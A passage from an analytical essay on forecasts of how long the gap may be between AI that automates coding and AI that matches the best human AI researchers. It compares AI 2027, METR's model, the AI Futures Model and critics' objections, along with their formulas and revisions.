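The interviews also suggest that researchers now rely partly on testing many ideas instead of judging which are most promising. One told METR that people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see which work. This makes a company less dependent on choosing well, as advocates of a short gap predicted. But it also takes more computing power, and people still supply most of the ideas and decide what counts as working.

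By the autumn of 2026, automated coding had probably made progress at Anthropic substantially faster, but people still chose the directions. This is to be expected just after coding is automated, whether the gap between automating coding and automating AI research turns out to be short or long. Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code only by May, and METR finished its work in October, which is too soon to distinguish a one-year gap from a ten-year one. Strictly, the gap may not have begun, because an automated coder has to replace the whole coding staff, and Anthropic's engineers still tell Claude what to build and check much of what it writes.

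## How forecasters model the gap

Nobody has yet observed the gap between an automated coder and a superhuman AI researcher, so estimates of its length come from models that mix measurements with guesses. These models differ mainly in how they treat research judgment. The AI 2027 forecast of April 2025 estimated how long people would need to develop it in AI. Models by Davidson and Epoch AI include it among the many tasks that AI gradually takes over. The AI Futures Model of December 2025 represents it with a separate number.

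### AI 2027: human research time divided by a speedup

Kokotajlo and Lifland began by imagining a company that has just built a superhuman coder but may not use it for research. The company hires nobody, buys no chips and can't train any model with more compute than it used to train the coder. They asked how long the company's staff would need to build a superhuman AI researcher, and considered four cases.

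| What the superhuman coder still lacks | Probability | Time people would need (80% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or almost nothing | 15% | None |
| New training tasks that need no more compute than the coder's did | 25% | 2 years (1–4) |
| New training tasks that need much more compute | 30% | About 5 years (2–15) |
| A scientific advance, such as learning from fewer examples | 30% | About 5 years (2–15) |

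The new training tasks would teach research skills, such as managing a team of coding agents, predicting the results of experiments before they run, or using knowledge six months out of date to guess which research has since proved useful. For the last case, Kokotajlo and Lifland expected a delay of years but not decades, because AI researchers had overcome many similar obstacles in the previous decade. They combined the cases into a 15% chance of no delay and an 85% chance of a delay with a median of four years.

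The next step was to allow for AI's help. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a superhuman coder would make research 5 times faster and a superhuman AI researcher 25 times faster, with the speedup rising from one to the other as the work progressed. If it rises by a constant percentage for each unit of work, then

gap = time people would need × (1/5 − 1/25) / ln 5

which comes to about a tenth of the time people would need. Four years of human work then takes 4.8 months, and ten years takes about one. Including the 15% chance of no delay lowers the median human time to about 3.3 years, which gives a gap of 0.33 years. The published simulation gave 0.3 years, with a one-in-ten chance of more than 0.95. Four professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave a longer combined estimate of 0.55 years, with a range of 0 to 2.1.

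The short gap therefore depends on an average speedup of about ten. If the speedup rose only from 2 to 5, four years of human work would take about 16 months. The four-year figure also assumes that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland reasoned that most obstacles serious enough to block an AI researcher in 2027 would also block the coder. If coding takes much longer to automate, that reasoning no longer applies in the same way.

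In December 2025 the AI Futures Project added a warning that the forecast relies substantially on intuition. Lifland and Jurkovic also disclosed a bug in the companion forecast of when the superhuman coder would arrive. In one example, AI halfway to that milestone should have made progress 1.87 times faster, but the program used 3.06. The bug shifted the median arrival date by about nine months but did not affect the estimate of the gap.

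### Models that count automated tasks

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes two models, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE, that divide AI research into many tasks. Both estimate how much effective compute must grow for AI to go from automating 20% of the tasks to all of them. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so doubling either has the same effect. Automating more tasks speeds up research, which makes software more efficient and lets AI automate still more tasks.

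The Full Takeoff Model, with Davidson's original settings, gave 2040 as the date for AI that can do almost everything. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and newer data moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, which also includes automation's effects on the wider economy, gives 2034 with its median settings.

Neither model has a milestone for judgment, so the gap isn't one of their results. METR built a simpler model of this kind, with eight parameters, that can be used to estimate something similar. The share of AI R&D that AI can automate is

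*f* = 1 / (1 + (*H*/*E*)^*v*)

where *E* is effective compute, *H* is the level at which AI can automate half of the work, and *v* is how quickly automation rises with effective compute. The share climbs quickly around one half and then ever more slowly, without reaching 100%. Going from 90% to 99% takes an increase in effective compute of 11^(1/*v*). METR puts 1/*v* between 1.5 and 4.2, and the midpoint gives an increase of about 930 times.

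METR assumed that in January 2026 software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and training compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. At that pace, going from 90% to 99% automation would take about 2.7 years, or between 1.4 and 3.9 years across METR's range for 1/*v*. Faster research would shorten this period. The period roughly matches the gap between automating coding and automating AI research if coding falls within the first 90% of the work and most research judgment within the rest, but the model doesn't specify which tasks AI automates last.

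The model's median date for 99% automation is 2032. That date depends most on *v* and on how quickly software improvements get harder to find. It depends much less on the weight given to labour, because compute grows quickly as well. With METR's range of weights and a fixed supply of chips, automating 99% of the work makes research only about 1.6 to 5 times faster.

METR deliberately made several conservative assumptions, including that AI never automates everything. It still concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people slow it on purpose. But a model that treats progress as a smooth curve can't represent a long pause in which AI does everything except choose research directions. It will miss that delay if judgment needs a new idea and not just more effective compute.

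### Judgment as a separate quantity

In the AI Futures Model, the gap is a stage that starts when an automated coder arrives and ends when AI's research taste matches that of the best human researcher. As in the formula given earlier, research effort is the number of experiments multiplied by taste.

The number of experiments depends on coding labour and experiment compute. With the default settings, quadrupling the number of coders has about the same effect as doubling each coder's speed. Labour and compute are slight complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87. Lifland estimates that unlimited coding labour would speed up research about 15 times, but this estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% range from 2 to 201.

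Taste has its own scale. A median researcher has a taste of 1, and one at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations higher, has a taste of 3.7. Each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. AI moves up this scale by a fixed number of standard deviations for every tenfold increase in effective compute. If progress kept a steady pace during the gap, its length would be

gap = (3.1 − *s*) / (*g* × *n*)

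where *s* is AI's position when coding is automated, *g* is how many standard deviations it gains from each tenfold increase in effective compute, and *n* is the number of tenfold increases a year.

The table uses METR's growth rates and invented values for the rest. In the first row, the automated coder has median taste, gains one standard deviation per tenfold increase, and makes software progress five times faster. Each later row changes only the values named in it.

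| Assumption | Gap |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 9.5 months |
| AI starts 1.5 standard deviations above the median | 5 months |
| AI gains half a standard deviation per tenfold increase | 19 months |
| A compute shortage limits the software speedup to 2 | 21 months |
| The shortage and the slower gain together | 41 months |

The real model recalculates the pace continuously, because better taste speeds up research while the remaining improvements get harder to find. It also assumes that AI replaces every researcher whose taste is worse than its own, so the company's taste is the average across the AI and the remaining researchers.

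The benefit of better taste therefore comes late. If AI with median taste replaces the bottom half of researchers, the company's average taste rises by only about 12%. AI that matches the best researcher multiplies it by about 3.4. At the start of the gap, most of the speedup has to come from faster coding, which is limited by the supply of chips.

### The gaps these settings produce

In December 2025, the model run with Kokotajlo's settings gave median dates of 2029 for an automated coder and 2030 for a superhuman AI researcher. He then pushed both dates back a year to account for factors outside the model. Either way, the medians are about a year apart. That difference is a good guide to the length of the gap, though not quite the same as the median gap.

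Lifland's published results cover a longer period, from the automated coder to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at virtually every intellectual task. The whole period lasted less than a year in 26% of his simulations and less than three years in 43%. A superhuman AI researcher arrives before superintelligence, so the gap between the automated coder and that researcher was under a year, and under three years, at least that often. After weighing factors that the model leaves out, Lifland raised his probabilities for the whole period to 30% for less than a year and 60% for less than three.

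Kwa, who wrote METR's simpler model, summarised the sensitivity analysis in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. The time from automated coder to superintelligence depended very strongly on *g* in the formula above, which is how quickly taste improves with effective compute. Several other parameters could make that time longer than six and a half years, including the taste of the first automated coder, the benefit of unlimited coding labour, and the loss from having a tenth of the experiment compute.

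The same parameter appears to explain most of the difference between the two AI Futures models. The AI 2027 calculation implied that once AI had automated all AI R&D, each doubling of research speed would take about 30% less time than the one before. Lifland and his co-authors estimated the improvement in taste from how quickly AI had passed through the human range in other fields. In their median result, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before if better taste were the only source of progress. Doublings still got faster in 38% of the simulations.

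As Lifland argued, the gap tends to be shorter when coding is automated sooner. Another reason for this in the model is that it assumes the supply of chips grows more slowly in later decades. When Kwa changed a setting meant to delay only the automated coder, the time from the automated coder to superintelligence rose from 2.7 years to over four. One of the model's developers got nearly the same result by delaying the coder in another way, and attributed it to slower growth in compute. Kokotajlo isn't sure about this pattern, because if coding is automated late, companies will already have built up an enormous stock of chips, which might make the remaining progress very fast.

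### How the forecasts moved before November 2026

In early 2026, forecasters mostly updated their dates for the automated coder. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative measures of progress were advancing at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. They raised that figure to about 75% in July. The scenario had allowed five months, from March to August 2027, between the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that gap would last almost eight months.

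By April, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the length of coding tasks AI could complete was doubling faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, he also lowered the task length he required of an automated coder from three years of human work to one year.

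That requirement has always been a weak point, because nobody knows how long a task AI must handle before a company could do without its programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore added a method based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI. They estimate how quickly the uplift minus 1 doubles, and extend the trend until the uplift reaches the level expected of an automated coder. If the uplift were 3 now and the uplift minus 1 doubled every six months, the uplift would be 5 after six months, 9 after a year and 17 after eighteen months.

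This is a more direct measure of coding automation, but it doesn't measure research judgment. Kokotajlo guesses that AI's research taste will be improving substantially by the time coding is 10 or 100 times faster. In his settings, AI reaches the taste of a median researcher at an AI company when coding is about ten times faster. He considers this a better guess than the model's method of inferring taste from task length.

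### Criticisms of the AI Futures Model

Kwa doubts that a company's taste is the average of its researchers' taste. By that measure, the three best researchers in a company of 1,000 would supply only about 1% of the total. But they may matter far more than that, because they may choose the directions that everyone else follows. If so, AI with ordinary taste would add even less than the model predicts, and the gap would be longer. One of the model's developers replied that they had meant to replace the average but ran out of time.

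Kwa also questions how the model treats taste far above the human range. In the model, an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would have about 50 times the taste, and Kwa has "no idea" whether anyone could find research ideas that much better. The developers point out that the model includes an upper limit on taste. They also have a survey in which a standard deviation was worth about the same near the top of the human range as lower down, though they warn against relying on it. Kwa's objection matters much more for superintelligence than for the gap, which ends when AI reaches the best human. The survey covers the range relevant to the gap, but only 12 people answered it.

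The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and its developers say that evidence supports only some of the values. One parameter sets whether each doubling of the length of tasks AI can complete gets easier, and according to METR, changing it could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's simpler model avoids this parameter by using the growth of software efficiency as a direct input instead of task length. Kwa also suggests that coding and research taste may be two ends of one range of skills. If so, modeling taste as a separate stage may describe a gap that won't exist.

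Taste may also depend on more than effective compute. If researchers acquire it by seeing the results of many experiments, AI's taste should depend on how many experiments it has learned from. Automated coding would then improve taste directly by producing more experiments to learn from, but a shortage of chips would slow this improvement as well as the research. What AI learned from old experiments might also become less useful as methods changed.

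### The November 2026 revision

The AI Futures Project's forecasts changed sharply after METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues took METR's estimate that the pace of progress had doubled, mostly because of AI, and calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times faster. Less than three months earlier, even under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, the forecast chance of a speedup that large by November 2026 had been less than 4%.

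Lifland and colleagues then forecast the superhuman AI researcher in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid 2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's R&D at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend how much research speeds up with each point on Epoch AI's capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
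| Davidson's simple model, if software can keep improving itself on fixed hardware | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The straight-line forecast for taste assumes no further acceleration from automation. It still gives 2027, because AI has recently been improving much faster than its long-term rate. The forecast from staff reports is later, even though staff may be overestimating the uplift.

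For the last method, Lifland and colleagues ran the AI Futures Model many times with different parameters and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate of a 1.7-times speedup in AI progress in November 2026. They got later dates when they also required the speedup to be only 1.2 times in May 2026, because the runs selected on the November figure alone typically had the speedup growing even faster than from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months.

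In the update, all the group's members now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance that one would arrive before 2029. The group's members also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Discarding simulations works well if only the model's parameters were wrong. But when an observation falls in the top 4% of the most aggressive forecast, the model itself may be flawed. The remaining simulations could then match November's speedup for the wrong reasons and forecast the following year poorly. Lifland and colleagues considered changes to both the parameters and the model, but reached no firm conclusion about where they had gone wrong.

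### Whether the expected gap has shortened

The revision brought the superhuman AI researcher forward by more than a year in Kokotajlo's forecast, probably mostly because the gap would start earlier rather than because it would be shorter. In April his median for the automated coder was mid 2028, and in August his median for the superhuman AI researcher was around the end of 2028. Comparing forecasts from different months gives only a rough estimate, but it suggests that he already expected a gap of well under a year.

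The new forecast limits how long the gap can be. Anthropic apparently had no automated coder by the autumn of 2026. If one arrives in early 2027 and a superhuman AI researcher follows before the end of the year, the gap is less than twelve months. If the coder arrives in the autumn, the gap is at most a few months, and the two could also arrive together. Someone who expects coding to be fully automated in early 2027 and judgment to take another five years has to reject the new forecast, even if they accept METR's estimate of the current speedup.

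Such a person could reasonably object that the estimate measures how fast Anthropic is progressing, not how good AI is at choosing research. The filtered simulations infer the second from the first by assuming a relationship between them. In the median simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's tests, in which leading models struggled to turn research ideas into workable experiments, and with METR's finding that people still led the most important work at Anthropic. But Epoch AI's tests compared models with expert standards, and nobody has tested median researchers in the same way.

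### Tadepalli's objections and longer forecasts

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that forecasters reacted too strongly to METR's assessment. One reason it gives is that growth in experiment compute could account for much of the acceleration. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times faster without any help from AI.

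Tadepalli also tests whether the reported labour uplift is believable by working out what a company would give up to keep it. If AI made each researcher seven times faster, research would go about 2.9 times faster by Greenblatt's formula. Losing 91% of experiment compute would slow research by the same factor. So would losing 98% of the staff, if making people seven times faster is worth as much as having 49 times as many. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would accept either loss to keep their AI.

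OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use the best current models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that either answer implies a labour uplift of about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%. These figures probably understate AI's total contribution, because GPT-5.2 was itself a useful coding model. The survey also comes from another company. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be higher than 1.3, though not by much.

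Google DeepMind's recent progress is a further reason to doubt that AI assistance is already the main driver of AI progress. If it were, the companies with the best assistants should have pulled further ahead. DeepMind's new Gemini models instead largely closed the gap with Anthropic's and OpenAI's public models, though many people had expected better internal models to keep those two companies ahead. Tadepalli concedes that Anthropic and OpenAI may still have better models internally. DeepMind could also have copied methods that its competitors discovered first.

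These objections weaken the case for both a short gap and an early date. If today's coding agents add only about 10% to the pace of progress, they do little to speed up the development of research judgment. Four years of work at the old pace would still take more than three and a half years. A true automated coder would help more, but the AI Futures Project could no longer use a 1.7-fold speedup to estimate how much more.

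Most forecasts of a slower transition predate METR's assessment. METR's simple model, which put 99% automation in 2032, dates from February 2026, and Greenblatt gave a median of 2031 for fully automated AI R&D in August. Forecasters have also tended to underestimate recent AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. These results are a reason to discount forecasts of slow progress in AI capabilities, but they are weaker evidence about judgment, which the usual tests of AI hardly measure.

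Measuring AI's research taste better would reduce uncertainty about the length of the gap more than another estimate of how fast companies are progressing. In the example with a 9.5-month gap, starting with an automated coder whose taste is one standard deviation below the median would add only about three months, but halving the rate at which taste improves would double the gap. Forecasters have estimated that rate mostly from AI's progress in other fields. To measure it directly, they would have to give successive models the same research decisions and compare the models' choices with those of researchers of known ability.
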